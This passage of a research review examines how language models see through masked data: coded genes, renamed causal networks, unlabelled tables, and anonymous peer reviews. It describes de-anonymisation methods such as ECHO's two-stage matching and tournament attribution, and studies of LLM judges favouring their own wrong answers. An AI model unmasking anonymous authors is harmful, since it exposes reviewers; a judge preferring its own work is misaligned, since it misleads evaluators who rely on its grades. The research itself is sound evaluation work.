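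The agents often didn't need the data. Zhang and Li gave five models ten questions that mention genes by name, without any data files. The three Claude models averaged 87% because they had learned enough biology in training to answer from the question alone.

Zhang and Li then replaced every gene symbol with a code, the same one throughout a task. This took more than a search-and-replace:

- They changed the symbols in every copy of the measurements, including the raw counts, and in the question, the options and the background text.
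- They deleted the other columns that described each gene, such as its number in the Ensembl database, because a reader could use those to look up the symbol.
- They replaced gene names inside the names of cell types, such as "CD14+ monocytes".
- They left out a question that described its gene as "the rod opsin gene", since nobody could answer it once the names were coded.

They had already rewritten every file with a single program to remove clues in the metadata. During development, one agent had worked out from a file name in a compressed file's header that Zhang and Li had made a swap in the data. A few symbols remained because the studies used them for other purposes. In one task, for example, the experimental groups were named after the mutated genes TET2 and DNMT3A.

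| Model | No data, names shown | No data, names coded | With data, names shown | With data, names coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 40% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 37% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 3% | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 87% | 30% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 87% | 27% | 90% | 83% |

When the models were given no data, the codes lowered the Claude models' average from 87% to 27%, which Zhang and Li describe as near chance. That average is a little misleading because it combines Haiku's 3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, with about 40% for the other two models. Some knowledge may therefore have survived in the stronger models.

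#### The question that the background gave away

A single question, about genes linked to the eye disease age-related macular degeneration, accounts for part of that knowledge. Even with the names coded and no data, the models answered it correctly in 80% of runs. The background text described the study well enough to identify it, and the models recalled its finding that these genes were active in Müller glia, a type of retinal cell. Without this question, the Claude average falls to 22%.

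The background seemed to matter little while the gene names were visible. Removing it from the 18 questions in the main study lowered the Claude models' accuracy without data only from 83% to 78%, because the names already gave the models most of the information needed to answer. Once the names were masked, the background was enough to identify the study behind one of the ten questions.

#### How far the codes worked

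Accuracy with the data hardly changed, falling from 94% to 91% on average for the Claude models. This suggests that masking can be effective without removing the evidence. The answer to each question is a statistic that an agent can compute from the file just as well when a gene has been renamed G21386. Interpreting a company's layoffs, by contrast, requires knowledge of the company.

Zhang and Li also edited the files so that the data supported a different answer, for example by swapping the measurements of two genes. The Claude models gave the new answer in 58% of runs when the names were visible and in 93% when codes replaced them. The codes evidently kept most of the models' prior knowledge out of their answers.

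But the experiment doesn't show that the genes themselves stayed hidden, because Zhang and Li never asked the models to name them. An agent that finds a coded gene active only in endothelial cells might well guess that it is PECAM1, the standard marker. For these questions, the guess would do little harm because the agent would already have found the answer in the data. It would matter more in a task like Cuccarese's, where the agent ranks genes as drug targets and could use what it knows about PECAM1 to rank it.

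### When a code becomes a name

A larger benchmark shows how hard it is to interpret a good score on coded data. In *GenoMorph*, Halder, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) present a system that names a disease when given a stretch of DNA and a question. They made a masked version of their benchmark that replaces the name of each gene or molecule with one fixed code. For example, BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, might become gene_1 in every training and test example.

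Halder and colleagues report that language models working only from text perform far worse when names are replaced with codes. GenoMorph scored 0.9725 with names and 0.9465 with codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They conclude that GenoMorph reasons from biological pathways and doesn't rely on memorised links between genes and diseases.

The collapse of the text-only models suggests that they had depended on the names. But there are two other possible explanations for GenoMorph's high score. One is that a system that trains on coded examples can learn which diseases go with gene_1, just as it could have learned which go with BRCA1, so that after enough examples the code becomes a new name. This can't happen when a model sees a coded table only once and has never trained on the codes.

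The DNA is also unmasked. A long enough sequence can directly identify the gene it comes from, because anyone can look it up in a database of the human genome. GenoMorph processes the sequence with another model trained on DNA, which may recognise well-known genes. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the system on genes and codes absent from its training data.

### Variable names and the shape of a diagram

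A causal network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Researchers use published networks as benchmarks for software that infers the arrows from data. A language model can help with this task, but it might recognise the benchmark and reproduce the published diagram from memory.

Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, tried to prevent this by renaming the variables in 26 such networks. In Asia, a small, famous network, the variable "asia" became "endemic_travel", and the subject became "respiratory_diagnosis". The new names had to keep their meaning because the models were supposed to reason about what causes what.

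After a concern came up in peer review, Kitson and Constantinou had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how easily someone could identify each network, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (with high confidence). It rated every network with the original names and with the aliases, both with the names alone and with a fuller description of each variable. These are the averages over the 26 networks:

| What the prompt included | Original names | Aliases |
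|---|---|---|
| Names only | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Names, descriptions, types and possible values | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The aliases lowered the average by only about one point. Adding descriptions raised it by about the same amount, so a network with aliases and descriptions was about as easy to identify as one with its original names alone.

The effect varied widely between networks. With names only, the score for an obscure network about crop mildew fell from 7 to 2. Four of the best-known networks scored 9 even with aliases. Claude recognised one of these, Alarm, partly because it had 37 variables, including groups related to ventricular or heart rate measurements. For the best-known networks, Claude could even match the aliases to the original variables. The number of variables and how they group can therefore identify a dataset after every name has changed.

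However, these ratings are a model's opinions about how recognisable the networks are, and they are imprecise. Claude rated a barley network 4 with its original names and 8 with the aliases, although hiding the names can hardly have made it easier to identify. Kitson and Constantinou describe the ratings as informed judgements, not objective measurements.

The three smaller models that proposed the arrows also don't seem to have reproduced the published diagrams from memory. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy of the published diagram, their combined diagram scored only 0.40 for Sachs, a protein-signalling network that Claude rated 9 even with aliases, and 0.41 for Hailfinder, a weather network with the same rating. Either the smaller models didn't recognise these networks, or they recognised them but couldn't recall the arrows.

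### Tables without column names

Stricter masks also remove the meaning of the columns. In an ordinary table, this leaves only the values, but a model may recognise some tables from those alone. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave models the beginning of a table, asked them to continue it, and found that they had memorised many popular public tables word for word. Removing the column names from such a table would not be enough to hide it.

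Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, measured how much column names help models classify newer data. They asked four models to classify rows from six tables without giving them any examples to learn from. In the masked version, a column such as "Age" became "Feature 2", and outcomes such as "yes" and "no" became "Class 1" and "Class 0". Two of the tables were synthetic and from 2025, and two others came out after the newest of the four models.

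Masking lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, by an average of about 20 percentage points. Most of this loss probably came from hiding what the columns meant, rather than from stopping the models recognising the tables. A model can't use what it knows about income to predict who will repay a loan if the income column is labelled only "Feature 2". Masking also lowered accuracy on tables of records that didn't exist when the models were trained, and memorisation can't explain that loss.

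Replacing the outcome names with codes made the loss look even larger. On a table of brain tumours with two outcomes, three of the four models fell from above 85% to 35% or less, which is worse than a coin toss. Without examples, a model can't determine which outcome is Class 0, so it may separate the patients quite well but swap the labels.

Removing column names therefore masks an unfamiliar table well, but it greatly hinders an analyst who has to understand what the columns mean. Qiu and colleagues didn't ask the models to identify the tables, so the recognition rate for tables masked this way is unknown.

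### Hypotheses and experimental conditions

Psychologists often hide the purpose of a study from human participants, who might change their behaviour if they guessed it. Researchers who use language models in place of participants tend to do the same.

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) studied models that simulate shoppers. Each simulated shopper sees one price and isn't told that others see different ones. They found that changing the price also changed what the model assumed about details the prompt left out, which the experiment was meant to hold constant. The model might take a high price to mean, for instance, that the shop is expensive or that rival products also cost more. The simulated demand then reflects these assumptions as well as the price, and can be implausible.

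A model can learn something from a single treatment value, even when it sees no other part of the experiment. A human shopper would also draw conclusions from a high price, but a real shopper can see the shop and the rival products, while the model has to infer them. Gui and Toubia found it more promising to tell the model about the experimental design, which means giving up the blinding.

However, this is inference about the setting, not the hypothesis. A model might assume from a high price that the shop is expensive without suspecting that someone is studying demand. There seem to be no published measurements of how often a model recovers a hidden hypothesis from masked materials.

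The closest evidence comes from Zhang and Li's question about macular degeneration, where the models recognised a published study and recalled its result. With a new study, a model would have no result to recall and would have to infer the hypothesis from the materials. That may be easy if the model is given two versions of a text that differ in one sentence, and much harder if it is given only one, but nobody has measured the difference.

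Testing whether a model can guess a study's hypothesis would be harder than testing whether it can identify a company, because there is no fixed list of possible hypotheses and many guesses would be partly right. The topic alone also reveals a lot, since anyone who reads a questionnaire about diet and mood can guess that the study links the two. A fair test would offer several plausible hypotheses on the same topic, for the same reason that Dehkordi and colleagues needed companies with similar amounts of news coverage.

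### Why price histories give less away

Two other results differ from these cases. Ten models showed no clear sign of recognising the stocks from the masked price records in KTD-FIN, and the language model in SeqMaestro's blinded run hardly ever mentioned a protein of the right kind. The number of candidates can't explain why the KTD-FIN result differs from the one for company news. KTD-FIN had 300 candidates and Dehkordi and colleagues had four, but each result is compared with its own baseline. The attackers in KTD-FIN did about as well as their baseline, while the commercial decision models in the company news study more than doubled theirs.

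Price histories also contain identifying information, since a program with a database of past prices could match them to their stocks. Like a long DNA sequence, a price history is anonymous only to a reader who hasn't memorised it and can't look it up.

The most likely explanation is that people write about some kinds of data more than others. A drug approval or a new store count appears next to the company's name in news reports, company filings and analysts' notes, and language models learn from such text. Hardly anyone writes that a share rose 0.8% on one day, fell 0.3% the next and then rose 1.1%, so a model has had little chance to learn which company that sequence belongs to.

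This is consistent with Lopez-Lira and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o could recall share prices and index levels, because recalling a price for a known company and date is a different task from naming the company behind a run of returns. Journalists write a great deal about the weeks when a whole market surges or crashes, so a summary of the market is more recognisable than the record of one share. This may explain why KTD-FIN seems to have hidden the stocks better than the dates.

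If this explanation is right, adding a little text could defeat a mask that works for numbers alone. The macular degeneration question and the causal networks suggest that one headline, a paragraph of background or a set of column descriptions may be enough. Zhu and colleagues hope to add news to KTD-FIN. If they do, researchers could test this explanation directly by giving the same models data on the same stocks with and without text.

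## Whether evaluators can tell who wrote the work they judge

When an evaluator grades an essay, a peer review or a chatbot's answer, the fact to hide is usually who wrote it. The author chose the topic, argument, references and words, so any part of the text can be a clue. The author may also be a model, sometimes the same one that does the grading.

### Guessing a scientist from an abstract

Many journals and conferences hide authors' names from reviewers so that reputation won't affect their judgment. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether hiding names would work when the reviewer is a language model. For each paper, they gave two models the title, the abstract and five names, one of them the paper's last author, and asked the models to rank the names from most to least likely author. They used papers from 2024 and 2025 and removed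 any that matched an earlier preprint. Twenty graduate researchers in machine learning did the same task with five papers each.

| Reader | The other four candidates | True author ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Any | 20% |
| Graduate researchers | Work on similar topics | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Drawn from any field | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Work on similar topics | 42% |
| Llama 3-70B | Work on similar topics | 40% |
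| Llama 3-70B | Work on similar topics, from a stricter source | 37% |

The model picked the true author from five names 42% of the time, and the researchers did so 11% of the time. Gloire and Mitra describe this as a nearly fourfold improvement on humans, but a random guess would be right 20% of the time, so the model did about twice as well as chance and the researchers did worse than chance. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the researchers' result, because they put the true author last in 39% of their judgements, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

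People who know nothing about the candidates should score about 20%, so something other than lack of knowledge must have lowered the human result to 11%. The scoring may have ranked the true author last whenever a participant gave several names the same confidence. Or many participants may have seen the same few papers, and those papers happened to mislead them. Either way, the result is weak evidence of what a human reviewer can do, and Gloire and Mitra concede that senior researchers might do better.

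The table also shows how much of the models' success came from topic. When the other candidates came from any field, Qwen could rule out a biologist as the author of a machine-learning paper. Its accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when all five candidates worked on similar topics. Llama lost another three points when the candidates came from OpenAlex, a database which seems to provide closer matches, but it still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing.

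Some of that margin could come from fame, because last authors are often senior and a model might pick the best-known name. Gloire and Mitra checked this by making the least-published author the target. The models' shortlists averaged about two names and included that author 52% of the time, compared with 54% for the most-published author and 40% for a random pair. Fame therefore doesn't explain the result, although the margin over chance is modest.

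### Naming a reviewer without a list

Both of those models date from 2024, and newer ones don't need the five names. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples to compare, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training, unlike the agents that identified people from interviews.

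The most convincing test used 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published these reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorised who wrote which. One of the researchers, who had been a programme chair of the conference, ran the experiment alone to keep the reviews private. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews. There were 3,342 reviewers, so guessing without reading the reviews would almost never be right.

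ICML publishes the names of most of its reviewers, so someone trying to unmask a reviewer would probably have a list of candidates. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable the 3,672 names on that list raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, since some reviewers had opted out of the list.

Desai and colleagues also measured how well a paper's topic identifies its authors. They took 34 new papers on language processing and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right for 76%. Much of the information that identifies an author is therefore in the abstract, which reviewers need.

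The risk that a model will recognize an author depends heavily on how much of their writing it has read. Desai and colleagues asked Fable to rate how well it knew each ICML reviewer, given only the name. It identified the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and for none by people it rated as unknown. Gloire and Mitra found that seniority hardly matters, but their models only had to choose among five names, which takes much less knowledge of each person than naming someone without a list.

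### Matching a review to the reviewer's own paper

Even if no model is very familiar with a reviewer, the reviewer's other writing may be available. Large conferences often require authors to review other submissions, so an anonymous review may be online at the same time as a paper by the same person. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) built a system to link such reviews to their writers' papers.

They needed reviews with known authors, so they used F1000, a publishing platform where reviewers sign their names. They removed the names and other direct identifiers, then matched each of 298 reviews against a median of 414 papers from the same research area. Each paper came with its authors' published reply to their own reviewers. The system works in two stages:

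- It compares the review with each paper and reply on content, such as shared technical terms, and on style. For part of the style comparison, it first replaces technical terms, citations and numbers with placeholders, so that only features such as function words, hedges and punctuation remain.
- A language model reads the review alongside each of the 20 best matches and scores how likely they are to have the same author. The system combines this score with the first one.

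The system ranked the reviewer's own paper first for 34.6% of reviews, compared with 0.5% for a random ranking. That version used GPT-6 Luna, and the whole test cost $2.74. With the stronger GPT-6 Astra, the figure rose to 56.4%. It could not have exceeded 67.4%, because the first stage left the reviewer's paper out of the top 20 for the other reviews.

Both content and style helped the system, which ranked the right paper first for 28.9% of reviews using content alone and 24.8% using style alone. Lermen and colleagues note that researchers who study writing style usually control for topic, but someone who only wants the author's name has no reason to do that.

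These results may not carry over exactly to conferences. A large conference has thousands of submissions rather than 414. Its authors also usually reply as a team, which makes the style of the reply a weaker clue. The attack is impossible if the organisers keep reviews private until the process is over.

Larger pools aren't necessarily a barrier. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) searches tens of thousands of texts with a knockout tournament. The method splits the candidates into small groups, and a model picks the text in each group most likely to share an author with the anonymous one. The winners go into new groups until a short list remains. With groups of ten, for example, four rounds would reduce 10,000 texts to one.

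A tournament picks the right text only if that text wins every round. If the model chose correctly 80% of the time, the right text would survive four rounds only 41% of the time. Zhang and Zhang therefore use a quick search to discard unlikely candidates, then run the tournament several times and combine the results by voting. They report accuracy well above chance on anonymised reviews.

### Telling one model's writing from another's

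A model that grades written work may also be able to tell whether a machine wrote it. In 2024, GPT-4o did little better than chance at this. In Desai and colleagues' tests on about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly labeled one of 9,687 human texts as AI-generated. An evaluator comparing essays by people and machines should therefore be treated as unblinded unless a test shows that it can't tell them apart.

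Recognising which model wrote a text is harder. In October 2025, *Know Thyself?* reported that models asked to choose among ten possible sources did no better than chance. Most also rarely claimed any text as their own, even when they had written it.

The newest models do far better, at least with text from the largest companies. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Always guessing the same one of these three companies would be right about a third of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol was right for only 59% of the texts, so not every leading model can do this reliably.

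The best model correctly attributed 35% of the texts from the other eight companies. The three stronger models attributed nearly all the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that Kimi and GLM learned from Claude's output and picked up its style.

Evaluators usually cannot identify the exact version of the model that wrote a text. Opus 5.5 identified it for about half the texts by three models released before mid-2025 but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. A model can learn to recognise another's writing only after people have published enough of it. A grader may therefore identify an answer as Anthropic's without identifying which new Claude wrote it.

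A grader that can't identify its own writing when asked may still react differently to it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about what to write next. The models were less uncertain after their own text than after another model's, even when both models had been told to write as a pirate.

### Why self-recognition might bias a judge

Developers often use a language model to compare answers, one of which may be its own. Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to favour its own output over better work by others. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, and proposed that self-preference comes partly from self-recognition. If they are right, hiding the author should reduce the bias.

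The evidence for a link between self-recognition and self-preference is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a contrasting study by Davidson and colleagues, who found no consistent self-recognition. When asked to pick out their own answer, the models chose the one they judged best. In that case, they would be claiming the answer as their own because they preferred it.

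In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested the idea by disguising the judge's own answers. Five models each answered four-option reading-comprehension questions on passages of about 4,200 words and wrote a short reason for each answer. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, with no names attached. Mahbub and Feng presented every pair in both orders and dropped any pair where the judge's choice changed.

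They focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was the wrong one, because preferring it there is clearly a mistake. In a separate conversation, they asked the judge which of the two answers it had written. Claiming to have written an answer correlated with preferring it, with a coefficient of 0.63.

That result fits the self-recognition hypothesis and Davidson and colleagues' explanation equally well. A judge that still rates its wrong answer as correct will prefer it, and may label it as its own for the same reason. To separate the two explanations, Mahbub and Feng had to change how recognisable an answer was without changing its content.

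### Changing two words, then all of them

Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters found no difference in quality. Yet the judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct competitor more often. The table shows the effect on four further judges that they tested:

| Judge | Chose the correct answer over its own wrong one | After two synonyms |
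|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The improvements are real but small, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The size of the improvement also doesn't correlate closely with the drop in recognition. Mistral Small improved most, although its recognition score fell by only about one percentage point.

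Changing two words helps, but recognition and self-preference both went up when Mahbub and Feng had the judge rewrite the competitor's answer in its own words to remove every difference in style.

Their explanation is that the two answers still disagreed, and only one supported the option the judge had chosen. With no difference in style, the judge picked that answer both when asked which was better and when asked which was its own. Agreement with the judge's choice can therefore identify an answer's author even after differences in style are removed. The judge may also have weakened the competitor's argument while rewriting it, since that argument conflicted with the judge's own choice.

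Another test paired the competitor's correct option with a reason written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the competitor. The three larger models became more likely to choose the correct option when the reason for it was in their own words, so style influenced them. The smaller models became less likely to choose it.

Masking cannot hide everything from a judge. A grader of reading comprehension has to see which option an answer supports, because that is what it grades, so it can also see whether the answer agrees with its own.

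### How much of the bias is about the self

A judge that got a question wrong is likely to misjudge other people's answers to it too. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook much of this ordinary error for self-preference. Their remedy is a control. For each question, they replace the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model and have the judge compare it with the same correct competitor. The bias is then

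Excess = *s*(own wrong answer) − *s*(another model's wrong answer)

where *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer. If a judge votes for its own mistakes 35% of the time and for other models' mistakes 30% of the time, only the extra 5 points can be self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all, and concluded that only about 10% of the measured bias exceeded the control. They reran Mahbub and Feng's reading test with three of the judges:

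| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 points |

The bias disappeared in the first two judges, but those are the small models, in which Mahbub and Feng had found little harmful self-preference. It remained in Llama 4 Scout, the only one of Mahbub and Feng's three larger models that Roytburg and colleagues retested as a judge. On this test, the two papers agree more than their titles suggest.

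The excess also varied widely around the 10% average, from negative for some judges to large and positive for others. On a test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time, and 23 percentage points of that remained after the control. Larger models generally kept more of the bias. The critique shows that many published figures are too high, but not that the capable models people would want to use as judges are free of the bias.

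The control also helps separate style from opinion. In one check, Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so agreement could not explain any difference. The results were similar, though less precise. Some judges therefore seem to favour something in their own answers besides the conclusion, such as the wording or the style of argument.

### Doctors' questions with the names hidden

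Medical questions rarely come with an answer key as simple as four options. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that American physicians had asked in practice. The same eight models then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without names. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues calculated

Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

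Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the author ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Comparing ranks of the same answer prevents a model from looking biased just because it writes well.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's bias was 0.97 places, but it could hardly have been higher, because the model ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers and the other judges already placed those answers about second on average.

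Ansari and colleagues then repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the author's name on every answer. The bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, though it should have grown if it depended on knowing the author. Hiding the names had therefore not reduced it.

The judges may have already recognised their own answers, so the names gave them no new information. Or they may have preferred answers similar to their own in length, level of detail and medical opinion, regardless of who wrote them. For example, a model that favours one drug as the first treatment will recommend it when answering and reward it when judging.

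The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The judges were not asked to identify the authors, and their prompt included an instruction not to try. Roytburg and colleagues' control can't be applied yet because it requires knowing which answers were wrong, and the physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers. The result does show that removing names is not enough to make a model a fair judge of its own work.

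### True and false labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task that involved no writing style. They gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and had each model pick 20 for a story without writing the story. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

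A simple program could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the judges didn't seem to favour their own selections. Although most gave them higher raw scores, the gap fell to 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good the selections were and how strict each judge was. That figure excludes two judges that barely distinguished between selections, each giving one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time for every quality they rated. With those two included, the gap was 0.18 points, though the overall effect was not significant in a statistical model that let the bias vary between judges.

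Chae and colleagues then took pairs of selections that the judge had scored about equally when blind, and labelled each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own, regardless of who had made it. Most judges scored selections labelled as their own higher than they had when blind, and scored the others lower.

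A similar effect appeared with full research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

This seems to conflict with the medical study, where names made little difference. One likely reason is that the labels differed. "Your own selection" identifies the judge as the author, whereas a name such as "GPT-5.6 Terra" does so only if the judge knows the name is its own. Names also carry reputations, which could shift judgments in the opposite direction. The medical judges also had eight detailed answers to compare, while a list of story ingredients gives a judge much less information.

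Developers should therefore still remove labels, especially those that identify the model as the author of the work. This matters most when a model revises its own drafts, because the prompt often includes such a label.

### What a mask can take out of a text

Labels are the easiest cue to remove, followed by references to the author's own work. Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 published peer reviews. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own papers and 17% of the rest. But only 106 reviews contained such citations, so deleting the citations would protect few reviewers.

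Formatting is also easy to standardise. Desai and colleagues' models associated curly quotation marks with GPT, spaces around dashes with Claude, and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks with Gemini. A short program could make these uniform, but it would not change the habits of argument that the models also detected, such as GPT's hedged claims and Claude's charity towards opposing views.

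Wording takes more work, and rewriting removes only part of what it reveals. Wang and Luo had a model rewrite the anonymous reviews and ran their attack again. They measured the information in each kind of clue in bits, as the improvement over guessing equally among the candidates:

| Version of the review | Own paper ranked first | Own paper in the top ten | Information in content | Information in style |
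|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.6% | 63.4% | 1.12 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Light edit for grammar and clarity | 22.1% | 56.7% | 1.12 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Full paraphrase in neutral English | 20.5% | 49.7% | 1.09 bits | 0.17 bits |

Paraphrasing removed more than half of the information in the style and almost none of the information in the content. The attack still gave style the same weight after the paraphrase, even though style had become a poor guide. Lowering that weight might recover some of the lost accuracy.

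Desai and colleagues got a larger effect when they asked Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the author's style, while keeping the meaning, in private reviews that they and two students contributed. Opus 5.5 and Argon named the author of about 41% of the originals and about 15% of the disguised versions. The rate fell least for papers and stories, probably because their subject matter reveals more about the author.

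When a judge compares models' answers, a third model should rewrite all of them. Mahbub and Feng's experiment shows the danger of letting the judge do the rewriting. Even a neutral rewrite would be unsuitable if the evaluator is supposed to grade the prose.

A rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the author's opinions, expertise and choice of problem. A reviewer or grader has to assess these, so a model that knows the author's work can still use them as clues. Masking is much more likely to work when the model doesn't know the author. Opus 5.5 read 91 stories by people it didn't know and named none of the writers, so removing the name may be enough for a student's essay or a first-time novelist's manuscript.

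## Whether recognition changes the model's answer

Recognising the subject of masked data causes look-ahead bias in a model's forecast only if the model also remembers what happened to the subject and that memory affects the forecast. A model might recognise Apple from its margins but not remember how the shares did in a particular week. Or it might remember and still answer from the figures in the prompt.

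A masked subject can also influence a model's answer when the model can't identify it. A coded gene, for example, may resemble the famous cancer genes closely enough that the model favours it too. Recognition rates alone therefore don't show how much harm a leak does, so researchers also have to examine the answers.

### Comparing answers with and without names

One way to do this is to ask the same question with and without the names. Cuccarese calls the procedure epistemic blinding and divides it into six steps:

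1. Find the columns that identify the subjects, such as gene symbols or tickers.
2. Give each name a random code, and use the same code in every table.
3. Look for other details that could reveal a subject, and decide whether to normalise, bin or drop them.
4. Shuffle the rows and turn the table into a prompt, keeping the column headings and units.
5. Send the coded prompt and a matching prompt with the real names to the same model in separate, fresh sessions, and compare the answers.
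6. Translate the codes back into names.

Cuccarese's purpose is to learn how much of an answer depends on the names. Cuccarese doesn't claim that the coded answers are better, since what a model knows about a gene may be true and useful.

Cuccarese ran the drug-target test on colorectal cancer and three other cancers, with 100 candidate genes each time:

| Cancer | Genes on both top-20 lists | Approved drug targets on each list |
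|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 18 | 6 of 6 |
| Pancreatic | 16 | 1 of 1 |
| Colorectal | 18 | 1 of 1 |
| Glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | 15 | 3 of 3 |

Revealing the gene names changed 16% of Claude's picks on average. Well-known genes tended to rise in the ranking and obscure ones to fall. In glioblastoma, the tumour suppressor PTEN rose from 15th to 3rd when the names were revealed, while DPP8, which had some of the strongest figures in the table, fell from 3rd to 9th.

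Claude's list contained every approved target both with and without the names. Cuccarese takes this as a sign that blinding doesn't hinder the search for valid targets, but the named list could not have contained more of them. The program that chose the 100 candidates had also evolved to rank approved targets highly, which may have made them easy to find.

The names seemed to matter more in a stock screen. Cuccarese had Claude choose the 20 best-value shares from about 500 companies, with the tickers either coded or revealed, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds. The coded and named lists shared 12 to 14 companies, so revealing the tickers changed about 35% of the picks.

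### What the name did for KRAS

KRAS ranked first in colorectal cancer under its own name and fifth as Gene_088. In the named run, Claude praised its "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", meaning that drugs already exist to block it. The table doesn't mention those drugs, so Claude must have learned about them in training. Claude therefore used outside knowledge in its explanation when it saw the name. Cuccarese treats this as direct evidence of how names bias the ranking, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its ranking. KRAS also had strong figures, and Claude might have ranked it first because of those and mentioned the drugs afterwards.

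The coded run is harder to interpret. If Claude didn't recognise Gene_088 as KRAS, hiding the name may have lowered the gene's rank by four places. But Claude's reasons in that run included a mutation hotspot at codon 12, which suggests that it may have recognised the gene anyway. If so, it still ranked four other genes above KRAS, so recognising the gene had less effect than seeing its name. The difference could also be chance, if KRAS's rank varies by several places when Claude repeats the task.

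Cuccarese's results can't settle this, because nobody asked Claude to identify the coded genes and each cancer comparison was a single run. The same two gaps affect the 16% figure:

- A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If two runs on the same coded table also shared only about 17 of 20 genes, the names might have had no effect at all.
- If Claude recognised some of the coded genes, it knew their identity in both runs, and the comparison understates how much that knowledge matters.

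The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than 16%. Cuccarese also argues that names matter most when the data are ambiguous, citing glioblastoma, where many genes had similarly weak signals and the lists differed most. But chance would produce the same pattern, since a small random change is more likely to reorder candidates that are nearly equal.

The stock screen is stronger evidence because it was repeated five times, but each repeat again compared a coded list with a named one. Without comparing two coded lists or two named lists, we can't tell how much of the 35% is noise. Cuccarese points out that two health insurers, Elevance and Cigna, rose in four of the five runs when Claude saw their tickers. If each shift were a coin toss, a company would have about a 19% chance of rising in at least four of the five runs, so we should expect a few such cases among dozens of companies.

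Even a real change in a model's picks may not change its results much. In KTD-FIN's trading test, for example, revealing names changed the models' reasons more than their returns.

### Remembering the outcome without using it

Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, measured recognition, memory and use separately. Two models predicted which of two companies would grow its revenue faster in the coming year. In one task, they compared AMD with Amazon for 2018, using only documents filed before 28 February of that year. They did 48 such tasks with the real company names and repeated them with codes in place of the names, but with the same dates and figures.

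| What Ye measured | Qwen 3.8 27B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Named the company from coded extracts | 66% | 79% |
| Recalled its later revenue to within 5%, given the name | 49% | 84% |
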